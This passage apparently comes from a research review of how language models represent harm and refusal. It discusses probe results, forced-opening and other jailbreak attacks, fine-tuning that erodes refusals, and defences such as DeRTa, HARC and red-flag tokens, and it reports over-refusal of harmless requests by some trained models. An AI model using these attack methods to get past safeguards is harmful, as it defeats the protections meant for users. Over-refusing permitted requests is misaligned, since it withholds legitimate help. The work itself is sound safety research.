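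The measurements probably overstate how well the model recognises harm. For each kind of attack, the researchers measured the signal at the token where it peaked, so the results don't show how long it lasts. The harmful and harmless answers also came from requests on different subjects, so H − B could reflect the topic, or alarming words the model has just written, as well as harm.

They also report that the refusal signal returns during these answers, too late to change their course. Part of this follows from the definitions. The average harmful answer scores higher than the average harmless one along R − H whenever

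(H − B) · (R − H) > 0,

and the positive cosines in both models show that this condition holds. A harmful answer would therefore appear to contain some refusal signal even if the model had no remaining tendency to refuse.

The low cosine in Llama needs similar care because H appears in both directions with opposite signs. If the three means differed in unrelated ways and by equal amounts, the cosine would be −0.5, so we should not expect a value near zero from two unrelated concepts.

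### Why a fixed probe can fail

The two sets of results may be compatible, because a probe trained at one position can fail at another even if the information is still there. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. At the end of the request, harmful cases lie near (2, 0) and harmless ones near (−2, 0), so a probe can separate them by the sign of the first number. After the opening of the answer, harmful cases lie near (5, 2) and harmless ones near (5, −2). The old probe labels everything harmful and scores 50%, while a new probe that used the sign of the second number would make no mistakes.

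In this example, both groups shifted past the old threshold, and the difference between them also rotated onto another axis. Reporting the AUC would reveal a pure shift, but only a retrained probe would reveal the rotation. Zhou and colleagues report the accuracy of a fixed probe, so their result could reflect a shift, a rotation or a real loss of the difference between the groups.

If the difference between the harmful and harmless groups rotates by an angle θ and nothing else changes, a fixed probe keeps a fraction cos θ of its original separation, so small rotations reduce it only slightly. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that harm probes from base models had similar AUCs on related models whose harm direction had rotated by up to 35°, where cos θ is 0.82.

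The rotation between request and answer can be much larger. In Qwen2.5-7B, Chua and colleagues found that the harm direction at the request and the one in the answer had a cosine similarity of only 0.19 at layer 12 and 0.31 at layer 27. At those angles, 79° and 72°, a fixed probe would lose roughly 70% to 80% of its separation. Rotation is a less convincing explanation for Zhou and colleagues' result, because they tested a Llama model and the two harm directions were better aligned in Llama 3.1.

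Kwon ran into the same problem with a fixed direction. On harmful requests to Qwen2.5-1.5B, the component of the activation along the harm direction was 2.80 at the start of an ordinary answer and 0.22 when Kwon forced the answer to open with agreement. It fell further, to −0.82, when the forced opening was harmless and unrelated to the request. The component evidently depended on the words at that position, and Kwon doesn't use it as evidence of whether the model still recognises harm.

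Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, measured how much a fixed probe can understate. They compared models before and after further fine-tuning, not different positions in an answer, but the method carries over. Their measure of separation is

d′ = (mean score for harmful requests − mean score for harmless requests) / pooled standard deviation.

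In models that had come to refuse less, a fixed linear probe at the last template token kept a median of 38% of its original separation, and a retrained probe kept 67%. By these figures, nearly half of the apparent loss was a change in how the activations encode the information, and retraining the probe didn't recover the rest.

Retraining a probe does not always recover the refusal signal. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026), splitting requests into unusual tokens weakened a model's refusal signal, and a retrained probe scored 0.397, the same as the fixed probe. The paper concludes that the signal was absent, not rotated. A fixed probe may therefore fail for either reason, and researchers have to check which one applies in each case.

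### Probes retrained at every position

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) made this check for harmful answers in *Align in Depth*. They rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with much the same wording, then applied the same attack method to both versions and collected the answers. They trained a separate linear probe for every layer and token position to distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones.

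The harmful substance appeared about 16 tokens into the answer in one attack and 187 tokens in another, and the probes became less accurate after that point. If the model kept track of harm, they should have become more accurate as the answers became more explicit. A shift or rotation between positions cannot explain the decline, because each position had its own probe.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model to keep harmful and harmless activations apart, then ran it on the same conversations. The probes separated the two better than before, especially late in the answers, so the text itself did not make the decline inevitable. Some information about harm therefore seems to fade in ordinary chat models, or at least becomes harder for a linear probe to find at a single token.

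Differences in method may explain why Chua and colleagues found a strong signal in the answer. Their harmful and harmless answers differed in subject, whereas *Align in Depth* compared answers to similarly worded requests, which are harder to tell apart. Chua and colleagues also averaged activations over 32 tokens. The activation at any one token depends heavily on that token and the next, and averaging reduces this variation by a factor of √32, or about 5.7, if it is independent from token to token. A signal too faint to detect at single tokens could therefore be clear in the average.

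Information that is hard to find at one token may be easier to find at another. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) found that probes at the final token of a request missed many disguised harmful requests, although evidence of harm was often visible at earlier tokens. Judging each request by its highest score at any token did not solve the problem, because it flagged too many safe requests.

*Any-Depth Alignment* inserted header tokens in the middle of answers, and probes detected harm best at those tokens. This doesn't show that the model was representing harm as it wrote, because the representation may have formed only when the model reached the header.

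### Bringing refusal back

Another approach is to change the activations and see whether the model refuses. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* with reasoning models that often answer harmful requests. They trained a probe to predict refusal and followed its score through the chain of thought. The score rose to about the same level as in better-behaved models and stayed there, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the visible answer.

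The drop alone could be another failure of a fixed probe, since those last tokens are formatting and look nothing like the reasoning before them. Better evidence comes from the attention heads that lowered the refusal score. Disabling 3% of them could bring the success rate of attacks below 10%, so these heads seem to have been suppressing a refusal that the model could still make. This interpretation holds only if the edited model still answers harmless requests.

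A forced opening reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 100% to 3%. Kwon then tried to restore the harm signal by adding the harm direction to the activations over different parts of the answer.

| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Only at the onset of the answer | 9% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Whole answer | 41% |

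The signal made a difference only near the beginning. But the "answer" here is just the forced words and the 18 tokens after them, so its second half starts about seven tokens after the forced words. When Kwon changed the model's state only at the generated tokens and not at the forced words, the model refused at most 3% of the requests. The model's state at the forced words therefore has to change, and a stronger harm signal later in the answer is not enough.

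Even in the first half, the effect is partial. In a related run, adding the harm direction brought back refusals for 48% of requests, while adding random directions of the same length did so for 14% on average, so some of the effect comes from disturbing the model in any direction. The harm direction came from the last token of the prompt, where signals for harm and refusal overlap, so adding it may have pushed the model towards refusing without making the request look more harmful.

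A broader intervention worked better. Kwon took the difference between the model's average state when it refuses and its average state after a forced opening, then added that difference during the first half of answers to new requests. Refusals rose to 74%, while adding a random direction produced none, and harmless requests were affected much less. The same procedure brought refusals to 69% in Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. These models can therefore return to refusing early in an answer. But the difference between the two states includes everything that separates refusing from complying, including word choice, so the experiment doesn't show that harm recognition was the missing part.

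### The pull of the opening words

Kwon also asked why the opening of an answer affects the rest so strongly. The opening may switch off a safety mechanism, or the model may simply be continuing the text so far, as any language model would. A base model can help decide between these explanations because it has no such mechanism.

Kwon blocked attention from the first few generated tokens to the forced opening. As a control, Kwon blocked the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt.

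| Model | Measure | No change | Opening blocked | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B chat | Refusals | 3% | 24% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | Harmful content | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | Harmful content | 68% | 30% | 66% |

The base models also depended on the opening, and blocking it removed more than half of their harmful content. Ordinary text continuation can therefore explain much of the opening's effect, without a mechanism that suppresses the recognition of harm. Safety training still made some difference, since the chat model moved more of the probability freed by blocking the opening to refusing words than the base model did.

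Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chat models. The forced opening was less effective on the 7-billion-parameter chat model, which still refused 24% of requests, and blocking attention to the opening didn't clearly raise that rate. The result for the small chat model is also modest, since it still failed to refuse 76% of requests.

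A model's tendency to continue text could lead it to continue a harmful answer in two ways. The opening might outweigh a harm signal that is still present, or the signal might by then be too weak to prevent it. Kwon's results make it less likely that the opening directly weakens the signal, but they don't measure how much of the signal reaches the answer.

### An experiment that would decide

An experiment to settle this question would pair similarly worded harmful and harmless requests and force the model to begin both answers with the same neutral words. Any difference in activations at those words would then have to come from the request, not from harmful words in the answer. Researchers would train a probe to detect harm at the request and apply it unchanged at each later position, alongside a probe retrained at that position. They would test both on topics left out of both probes' training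 data. If only the retrained probe succeeded, the information about harm would have changed form. If both failed in every layer, even with averaging over several tokens, the information would probably have faded.

A successful retrained probe would not prove that the model treats the request as harmful. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a direction in Gemma 3 that separated true answers from false ones. After the user told the model to answer everything with the opposite, true and false answers switched sides along that direction, and ethical and unethical answers did the same along another. The researchers then trained a factuality probe that could withstand this instruction, but it still reversed during role-play, though only on questions related to the conversation. A probe retrained after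 such a reversal would separate true from false answers perfectly, even though the model now represented false answers the way it had represented true ones.

The last step therefore has to be an intervention. At each position, researchers could copy only the harm signal from a run in which the model refuses into one in which it complies. If this restored refusal where the retrained probe had failed, the model had not been recognising the harm. If the probe had succeeded, and refusal returned when researchers added the refusal direction but not when they strengthened the harm signal, the model was recognising the harm but this recognition was not leading it to refuse. Researchers would again use random directions as a control, and would use the harmless requests to check whether the intervention had just made the model more likely to refuse in general.

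## What later fine-tuning removes

Developers often fine-tune a chat model again for a particular task, and this can weaken its refusals even when none of the new training data are harmful. If refusal is only a learned tendency to open answers in a certain way, the new training needs only to change how answers open. If refusal depends on a representation of harm, the training could damage the representation, or leave it intact but stop it from leading to refusal. Refusal rates can't distinguish these last two cases, because the model complies with harmful requests in both.

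### Change at the first tokens

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on a small set of harmful requests and answers. The share of harmful answers on their benchmark rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

Fine-tuning changed the model's output most at the first few tokens of the response, where the loss and gradient were also largest, and changed it little at later tokens. Qi and colleagues measured this by having the fine-tuned model answer the benchmark requests and computing its KL divergence from the original chat model at each token.

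A new opening probably doesn't account for the whole rise. When Qi and colleagues forced the original model to begin with 40 tokens of a harmful answer, it gave harmful answers to only 57.0% of the benchmark requests. If fine-tuning had changed only the opening, we would expect a similar rate from the fine-tuned model, but its rate was 87.9%. The comparison is inexact because the forced openings came from another model, and Llama may continue its own openings more readily.

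### Protecting the first five positions

If most of the damage comes from a changed opening, preventing that change should keep the model safe. Qi and colleagues tested this with the loss

−Σ (2/βₜ) log σ(βₜ log [p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / p₀(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]),

where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ the probability under the original chat model, σ the logistic function, and βₜ the strength of the constraint at position t. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

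Let r be the ratio p/p₀ for the token in the training example. The loss multiplies the ordinary gradient at that token by

2 / (1 + r^βₜ).

When training starts, r is 1, so this factor is also 1. Once a token has become ten times as likely as it was at the start, the factor is 0.48 at the first position, 0.02 at each of the next four and 0.89 at later ones. The model therefore soon stops learning a new opening but continues to learn the rest of the answer.

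The table gives harmful-answer rates after fine-tuning with the usual loss and with the constrained one. Before fine-tuning, no rate was above 2%.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2, usual | Llama 2, constrained | Gemma, usual | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests and answers | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Examples of an always obedient assistant | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
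| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

The constraint cost little on the harmless tasks. The largest loss was in mathematics, where Llama's accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

These results are good evidence that fine-tuning weakens refusal mainly by changing how answers begin. They don't show that the rest of the answer stays safe, because in these tests the model chose its own opening. A model trained this way on harmful data has learned to write harmful continuations, and might be less safe than the original model after a forced opening.

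The results also don't show whether ordinary fine-tuning damages the recognition of harm. The constrained models refuse harmful requests and perform well on harmless tasks, so they must have kept the information needed to tell the two apart. But the constraint shrinks the largest gradients, which might otherwise have changed the models' internal representations as well as their opening words.

### Protecting particular words

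Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, constrained particular words at every position. To find these "safety tokens", they ran the chat and base versions of Qwen2.5-7B over the chat model's answers to harmful questions. They scored each token v in the vocabulary by the average of

p_chat(v) − p_base(v)

over all positions, and kept the 50 tokens with the highest scores. The top ten include "I", "cannot" and "provide", but also "or" and a comma.

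Raising the scores of these 50 safety tokens at every step of the answer cut Qwen2.5-7B's harmful-answer rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising those of random tokens left it at 35.0%. Forbidding the safety tokens raised the rate only to 41.5%, which suggests that the model could usually avoid a harmful answer without them, although Wang and colleagues conclude that safety depends strongly on them. The test appears to use the base model. If so, it resembles Qi and colleagues' forced refusals and doesn't show what the chat model depends on.

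When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on mathematics problems mixed with some harmful examples, it became less safe and less confident in the safety tokens. They then penalized departures from the original model's probabilities for those tokens, weighting the highest-scoring tokens more heavily. Across several models and tasks, this kept the harmful-answer rate at 5.75–9.27% on one benchmark and 13.5–29.5% on another, with task accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

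Many of the safety tokens are typical opening words, so protecting them overlaps with protecting the first positions. The experiments also measure only output probabilities and answers. They show that keeping refusal words probable helps preserve refusal, but not whether a model has stopped recognising harm when those words become improbable.

### Harm probes after fine-tuning

Researchers have to look at a model's activations to tell whether it has stopped recognizing harm or only stopped refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions had "minimal impact" on their internal judgment of harm. The paper's Latent Guard detector also still worked after the fine-tuning.

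In one sentence of their forum summary, the researchers say the opposite, that the fine-tuned model still views harmful instructions "as harmless". They evidently meant "harmful", since the preceding sentence calls the judgment robust and the abstract and project page both support that reading.

Cao and colleagues tested harmless fine-tuning data much more broadly, making 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. General instructions and coding exercises often weakened refusal, while mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly did not. In 84 of the 138 versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

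They trained harm probes on the original models and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. The table shows how much of the original separation d′ between harmful and harmless requests remained (1 means no change). For comparison, they trained a probe for a property unrelated to harm, whether a request was longer than usual.

| Probe and test requests | Last instruction token, refusal weakened | Last instruction token, refusal kept | Last template token, refusal weakened | Last template token, refusal kept |
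|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, familiar sources | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Harm, new sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Length of request | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

After fine-tuning, the harm probe at the last instruction token worked as well as before on requests from familiar sources, even in a model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last template token, the representations of harmful requests moved towards those of harmless requests, which stayed where they were. The length probe also got worse there, so fine-tuning disturbs that token's representations in general. But the loss of harm separation followed the loss of refusal much more closely than the length probe's decline did.

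The same pattern appeared among the requests to a single model. The scale here sets the original model's average at 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones. At the last template token, the harmful requests that fine-tuned models complied with had a median of 0.39, compared with 0.62 for those they refused. At the last instruction token, the requests they complied with were still at 0.95.

This is strong evidence against the idea that harmless fine-tuning erases the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. The change occurs at the token where the model generates its first word, which fits Qi and colleagues' findings. But in five of the eight models it was already visible halfway through the layers, so it affects more than the choice of that word.

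The probes may detect more than harm. On requests from new sources, the original models' probes at the last instruction token detected only 27–51% of harmful requests at their usual threshold. They flagged just 1–6% of harmless requests written to look harmful, so they weren't only responding to alarming words. But some of their near-perfect accuracy on familiar sources must come from other differences between the collections. Like other probe results, these don't show that the fine-tuned models use the information.

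### A refusal signal that loses to compliance

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning on harmless examples leaves the refusal signal in place but lets a stronger compliance signal override it. In their experiments, fine-tuning on 100 such examples raised the rate of harmful answers from near zero to as much as 85.7%.

They converted the activations at each layer into scores for possible first words, and measured the margin

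m = max zᵣ − max z_c,

where r runs over refusing words and c over complying ones. In the safety-trained model, the margin became positive near the output. After fine-tuning, the refusing words still gained support in the middle and late layers, but the complying words gained more and did so earlier.

Guo and colleagues then copied activations between the two models as both processed the same request, and found the largest effect at the final layer. This is almost unavoidable, because copying the final activation copies the other model's choice of first word. The result therefore doesn't show that the damage from fine-tuning occurs in that layer, and Cao and colleagues' probes suggest that it begins earlier.

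Guo and colleagues also halved the harmful-answer rate by forcing answers to start with a fixed refusal, and they take this as evidence that the model had kept its representations of harm. But this is weak evidence that the model still recognized harm, because Qi and colleagues got a larger effect with base models, which had never had safety training. Training on a small number of safety examples also restored refusal. That is better evidence that useful information remained, though a model might also have relearned a simple cue from so few examples.

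### Harmless requests that the model refuses

Harmless data may weaken refusal by teaching the model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this by making harmless requests sound dangerous and pairing them with ordinary helpful answers. If the model learns only that these requests are acceptable, its response to harmful ones should not change.

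In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on harmless requests with alarming words inserted. The table gives the share of these requests that the model refused before fine-tuning, and the share of harmful test requests that it no longer refused afterwards.

| Alarming words in the training requests | Altered requests refused before | Harmful requests not refused after |
|---|---|---|
| One, at a random place | 33% | 11% |
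| Four, at the start | 100% | 17% |
| Four, at the end | 94% | 5% |
| Four, at random places | 91% | 69% |

The same four words had a far greater effect when scattered than when they always came at the end, although the model initially refused the two sets of requests about equally often. Wang and colleagues suggest that when the words have a fixed place, the model can learn to ignore them there and otherwise keep its refusal behaviour, but that it can't do this when they are scattered, so it learns to refuse less in general. If so, a model can tie an exception to a place in the request, just as it may tie refusal to a place in the answer. The experiment used one training run per condition and didn't directly test whether the model was ignoring the words' fixed place.

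The researchers also rewrote whole requests to make the model more likely to refuse them. In four sets built from the same 100 examples, the model initially refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests. After training on these sets, its answers to harmful requests had average harm scores of 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively, on a scale from 1 to 5. The answers in the training data were identical across the sets, so the effect came from the wording of the requests.

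Wang and colleagues believe that the change from refusing to answering causes the damage and that the wording alone would not. To test this, they trained the model on 1,000 rewritten requests with refusals as the answers. As they had predicted, it then refused every harmful request, but it also refused all 200 ordinary harmless requests in a separate test. When they trained with 154 different refusals instead of one, it still refused 66.5% of the harmless requests. They call the control "attempted and unresolved" because the model refused too many harmless requests for them to tell whether selective refusal would have survived. A better version would use refusals as varied as the ordinary answers.

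None of these experiments measured whether the fine-tuned models still recognised harm. The models may have learned to disregard alarming words, to refuse less often regardless of the request, or to represent harmful requests as less harmful. Applying Cao and colleagues' probes to the same models could help distinguish these possibilities.

### Traces of earlier harmful training

In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested what remains of harmful training after safety training. They gave some Qwen1.5 models only safety training, and trained others on 1,000 harmful examples before giving them the same safety training. Both groups ended up refusing nearly all harmful test requests. When both then received the same further harmful training, the models that had been trained on harmful examples before lost their refusals faster at first.

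Before that last step, Yang and colleagues looked for a difference inside the models. At four points in each answer, they converted the activations into a list of the 20 words the model was closest to producing. An AI judge then counted the words that named a harmful goal or a means of achieving it. In one refusal, the list included "phishing".

The previously exposed models had more such words on average at all three sizes, but the difference was small. It was largest in the 4-billion-parameter model, at about one extra word for every ten lists. With a simpler way of converting activations into words, the difference disappeared in the smallest model and shrank by more than half in the other two.

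Yang and colleagues describe the words as hazardous concepts that remain accessible behind a refusal. But a model needs some of the same concepts to recognise what a harmful request is about, so finding "phishing" in its activations doesn't show that it is inclined to help. The models also wrote their own answers, so a refusal that names the subject of the request might produce more of these words. The study shows that models with equal refusal rates can differ in how easily their refusal breaks down, but it doesn't measure whether either group recognises harm better.

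### Incoherent answers and automated judges

Fine-tuning can also make a model answer harmful requests with garbled or irrelevant text. A test that searches for refusal phrases counts this text as harmful, and an automated judge may score it unpredictably. As a result, a model that has become worse at writing can appear to comply with harmful requests more often.

The two kinds of score differ considerably in *Safety Offset Learning*. After training on the rewritten requests, 94% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to harmful requests contained no refusal phrase, but their average harm score was only 2.82 out of 5. In a smaller Llama model, adding 2,000 dialogue summaries to the training data raised the share without a refusal phrase from 94% to 96%, while the harm score fell from 2.47 to 1.90. The extra data seems to have helped a lot when judged by harm score, but not when judged by refusal phrases.

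Judges also make mistakes. When asked for a fake news story that would cause panic, the fine-tuned model wrote a fairly ordinary article about climate change, and the judge gave it the highest harm score. Cao and colleagues used two judges and a separate label for incoherent text. The judges agreed on 98.7% of answers when fine-tuning trained only a small set of added weights, but on 93.3% when it trained all the weights, which produced less fluent answers.

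Such differences may help explain why studies disagree about how dangerous it is to fine-tune on harmless data. Cao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B complied with at least 34% of harmful requests after training on Alpaca. *Safety Offset Learning* trained the same model on a cleaned version of Alpaca and tested it on the benchmark that supplied most of Cao and colleagues' harmful requests. Its average harm score was 1.13, which means that at most 13% of its answers scored above the minimum. The studies also used different training settings, so scoring is only one possible reason for the gap.

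## Whether training refusal at every position teaches harm

Safety training data rarely shows a model refusing partway through an answer. Developers can add such examples, and if the problem is where refusals appear in the data, the trained model should stop harmful answers at any point. This could be because it has learned to recognise harm better, or because it now reacts at every token to cues that used to matter only at the start. Either change would help against attacks that force the opening words of an answer. But a model that relies on cues should make more mistakes than one that recognises harm, both on harmless requests that sound dangerous and on disguised harmful requests.

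### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues built training examples from a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. Each example supplies the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and trains the model to continue with the refusal. The loss is

−log p(r | x, h₁ … h_k),

where k is 0 half of the time and otherwise a random number from 1 to 100. The resulting text is odd, because the answer gives part of a first step and then breaks off into "I cannot fulfill your request".

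Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 of these triplets. They also included ordinary instructions paired with the original model's answers, to keep the rest of its behaviour unchanged. The table gives the rate of harmful answers to their 330 harmful requests.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forced opening of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forced opening of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
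| Machine-generated suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

After this training, the model also diverged much more from the base model at later tokens of harmful answers. Its answers to ordinary instructions were nearly as good as before, beating an older OpenAI model's answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

The 256 examples probably taught the model to use information it already had at positions where it had not used it before, rather than teaching it what harm is. That information could be about the request rather than the answer. Every partial harmful answer in the training data follows a harmful request, so the model could learn to look back at the request at each token and refuse if the request was harmful, without evaluating its own text.

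The forced openings in the test also closely resemble the training examples, and none was longer than the longest training prefix. Similar training in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* worked less well when the harmful passage interrupted a refusal, so the training generalized only partly to a new arrangement of the text.

### A refusal target at every token

Yuan and colleagues, who had traced late failures to refusal position bias, also used recovery examples but thought that one change of course per example was too few. Their method, Decoupled Refusal Training (DeRTa), minimises

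−log p(r | x, h₁ … h_k) − Σ log p("sorry" | x, h₁ … hₜ₋₁),

where k is a random length up to that of the whole harmful answer, and the sum runs over every position t in that answer. The first term is the recovery example. The second, which they call reinforced transition optimisation, trains the model to say "sorry" at each position. Neither term rewards the model for writing the harmful tokens.

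Suppose the request is about breaking into a house, and the harmful answer begins "First find a window". If k is 2, the first term trains the model to follow "First find" with a complete refusal. The second term adds a target at each of the four positions.

| Answer so far | Next word in the harmful answer | Word the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | First | sorry |
| First | find | sorry |
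| First find | a | sorry |
| First find a | window | sorry |

A harmful answer of 200 tokens would give one change of course under the first term and 200 under the second.

Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3-70B on 60,000 ordinary examples and 3,000 harmful requests, then attacked the model and judged its answers by hand. Four of the attacks were black-box tests, which change only the prompt. The table shows the average rate of harmful answers across those four, the rate for the one that hides the request in a programming task, and the rate for a white-box test that removes the chat template and presents the request as text to complete.

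| Safety training | Black-box average | Hidden in code | Template removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 63.6% | 86.0% | 95.0% |
| With harmful prefixes | 55.8% | 88.0% | 25.0% |
| With transition training | 17.6% | 28.0% | 5.0% |
| With both | 11.8% | 21.5% | 4.0% |

Training with harmful prefixes helped greatly when the model was completing text, which resembles a forced opening, but not at all when the request was hidden in code. Transition training helped in both cases. In the programming task, the harmful request emerges only once the model has written part of the code, and Yuan and colleagues show an example in which the DeRTa model refuses at that point. This example is some of the best evidence that the training makes a model respond to its own text. The refusal rate alone is weaker evidence, because transition training also includes a "sorry" at the first position, so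 the model may have refused more of these tasks immediately.

Exposure to harmful answers doesn't explain the gain. When Yuan and colleagues trained the model with DPO on the same safe and harmful answers, it did no better on the programming task.

### Better recognition or a lower threshold

Two further results seem to support the view that the model represents harm. Although the safety data were in English, the trained model also stayed safe on crime-related prompts in French, Spanish, German and Chinese. After training with the versions of DeRTa, 50–55% of refusals also came after the start of the answer, compared with 20% after ordinary training. With transition training, 22.3% of responses contained a refusal beyond the 30th token.

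The language test rules out the explanation that the model reacts to a list of English words, but not that it reacts to criminal subjects in general, which a multilingual model could represent in much the same way in every language. All 1,000 prompts were harmful, so a model that refused too much would also have passed. The late refusals are even weaker evidence, because DeRTa trains the model to say "sorry" at late positions and would produce late refusals whatever triggered them. Under stricter scoring, the model nearly always refused before giving any harmful step. That is good for safety, but it means that harmful steps already in the response rarely triggered the refusal.

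Over-refusal is the main evidence that DeRTa spreads a refusal cue across positions rather than teaching the model to represent harm. On XSTest's harmless requests, the refusal rate was 18.8% after ordinary training and 64.0% after DeRTa. When Yuan and colleagues added 200 borderline examples to the DeRTa training data, that rate fell to 18.0%, but the average harmful-answer rate across all six attacks rose from 8.8% to 13.2%.

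A rough calculation can separate better recognition from a greater readiness to refuse. Suppose the model refuses whenever an internal score passes a threshold, and the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow normal distributions of equal width. The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is

d′ = z(share of harmful requests blocked) − z(share of harmless requests refused),

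where z converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Lowering the threshold raises both shares but leaves d′ unchanged.

| Safety training | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 70.6% | 18.8% | 0.34 |
| DeRTa | 8.8% | 64.0% | 0.99 |
| DeRTa with borderline examples | 13.2% | 18.0% | 2.03 |

If DeRTa had only lowered the model's threshold for refusing, the model would have had to refuse about 84% of the harmless requests to block 91.2% of the harmful ones. It refused 64.0% of the harmless requests, which suggests that it also got somewhat better at telling the two kinds apart. The larger improvement came from the borderline examples, which teach the model what not to refuse and are unrelated to late positions.

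These d′ values are only useful for comparing the rows. The harmful requests were disguised and the harmless ones were not, and a model can avoid a harmful answer without refusing. The last row may also be too favourable, because the 200 borderline examples came from XSTest and the test used its remaining prompts, so the model could have learned the benchmark's style.

This kind of training may make models refuse harmless requests. In ordinary chat models, Zhang and colleagues found harm much harder to detect at the tokens of the answer than at an inserted assistant header. DeRTa trains refusal at those answer tokens. Either the training makes harm easier to detect there, or the model has to rely on a weak signal, which would make it refuse too often. Probing those tokens before and after DeRTa training could show which happens.

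### Tying refusal to the harm signal

Developers can train on the activations instead of adding refusals at more positions. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) ablates the refusal direction with some probability during training. Chua and colleagues found a strong harm signal in answers that the model did not stop, then designed HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) to make that signal lead to refusal.

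Let a be the cosine similarity between the harm direction and the activation at the last instruction token, and b the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the template token after it. For a harmful request, HARC's coupling loss is

max(0, m − a) + max(0, m − b),

where m is a target that both similarities should reach. For a harmless request it is max(0, a) + max(0, b), which pushes both down to zero or below. Chua and colleagues apply the same losses to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the answer, using the harm and refusal directions computed there. They also train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and penalise any change in its answers to harmless ones.

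Despite its name, the loss contains no term that makes refusal depend on the harm signal. If m is 0.3, a is 0.4 and b is 0.1, the harm term is zero and the refusal term is 0.2. The refusal term would still be 0.2 if a were −0.4. The loss trains the two signals to rise on the same requests, and Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling arises only indirectly during training.

The training still lowered the average harmful-answer rate across four kinds of attack, from 43.0% to 9.2% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% in Qwen2.5-7B. Over-refusal on XSTest also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5% in Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% in Qwen. On a second set of harmless requests, it rose slightly in Llama, from 7.4% to 8.1%, and fell in Qwen. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same requests and refusals left Llama with 15.7% harmful answers and raised its over-refusal on XSTest to 23.9%. This comparison suggests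 that over-refusal depends on the training method as well as the data, although the penalty for changing harmless answers may explain much of the difference.

HARC helped little against requests disguised as code, where Llama's harmful-answer rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%. According to Chua and colleagues, the activations for these requests are nearly perpendicular to both directions, so the loss gives almost no gradient. The gradient claim can't be right as stated, because the gradient of a cosine with respect to the activation is largest when the two vectors are perpendicular. More likely, the training data contained few such requests and the model doesn't represent them as similar to plain harmful ones. Either way, Chua and colleagues are right that HARC amplifies a harm signal the model already has rather than building a new one. Fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples was enough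 to break HARC.

### Flagging harm without refusing

Refusal combines detecting harm with changing what the model writes. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, trained only the detection. They took an unused token from the model's vocabulary and trained the model to produce it at any point in a harmful answer. Software can then withhold the answer if the probability of this red flag token passes a threshold.

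The loss has three parts. The first raises the probability of the flag at every position up to a randomly chosen point in a harmful answer. The second keeps the text after the flag close to what the original model would have written, so the model doesn't learn to refuse. The third keeps answers to harmless requests unchanged.

In Llama, Mistral and Phi models of modest size, the flag and the models' existing refusals together stopped nearly all harmful answers under forced openings and repeated sampling, with almost no loss on general benchmarks. Removing the refusal direction from Llama did not stop it from producing the flag, as one would expect if the flag depended on a separate representation of harm. However, the same edit made the flag ineffective in Mistral and Phi.

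Xhonneux and colleagues also trained a version that produces the flag only at the first position of the answer. In nearly all of these tests, it did about as well as the version trained at every position. But when they fine-tuned Llama on about 100 harmful examples and then added the weight changes that produce the flag, the version trained at every position still detected harmful answers, with a much better balance between detections and false alarms than the first-position version.

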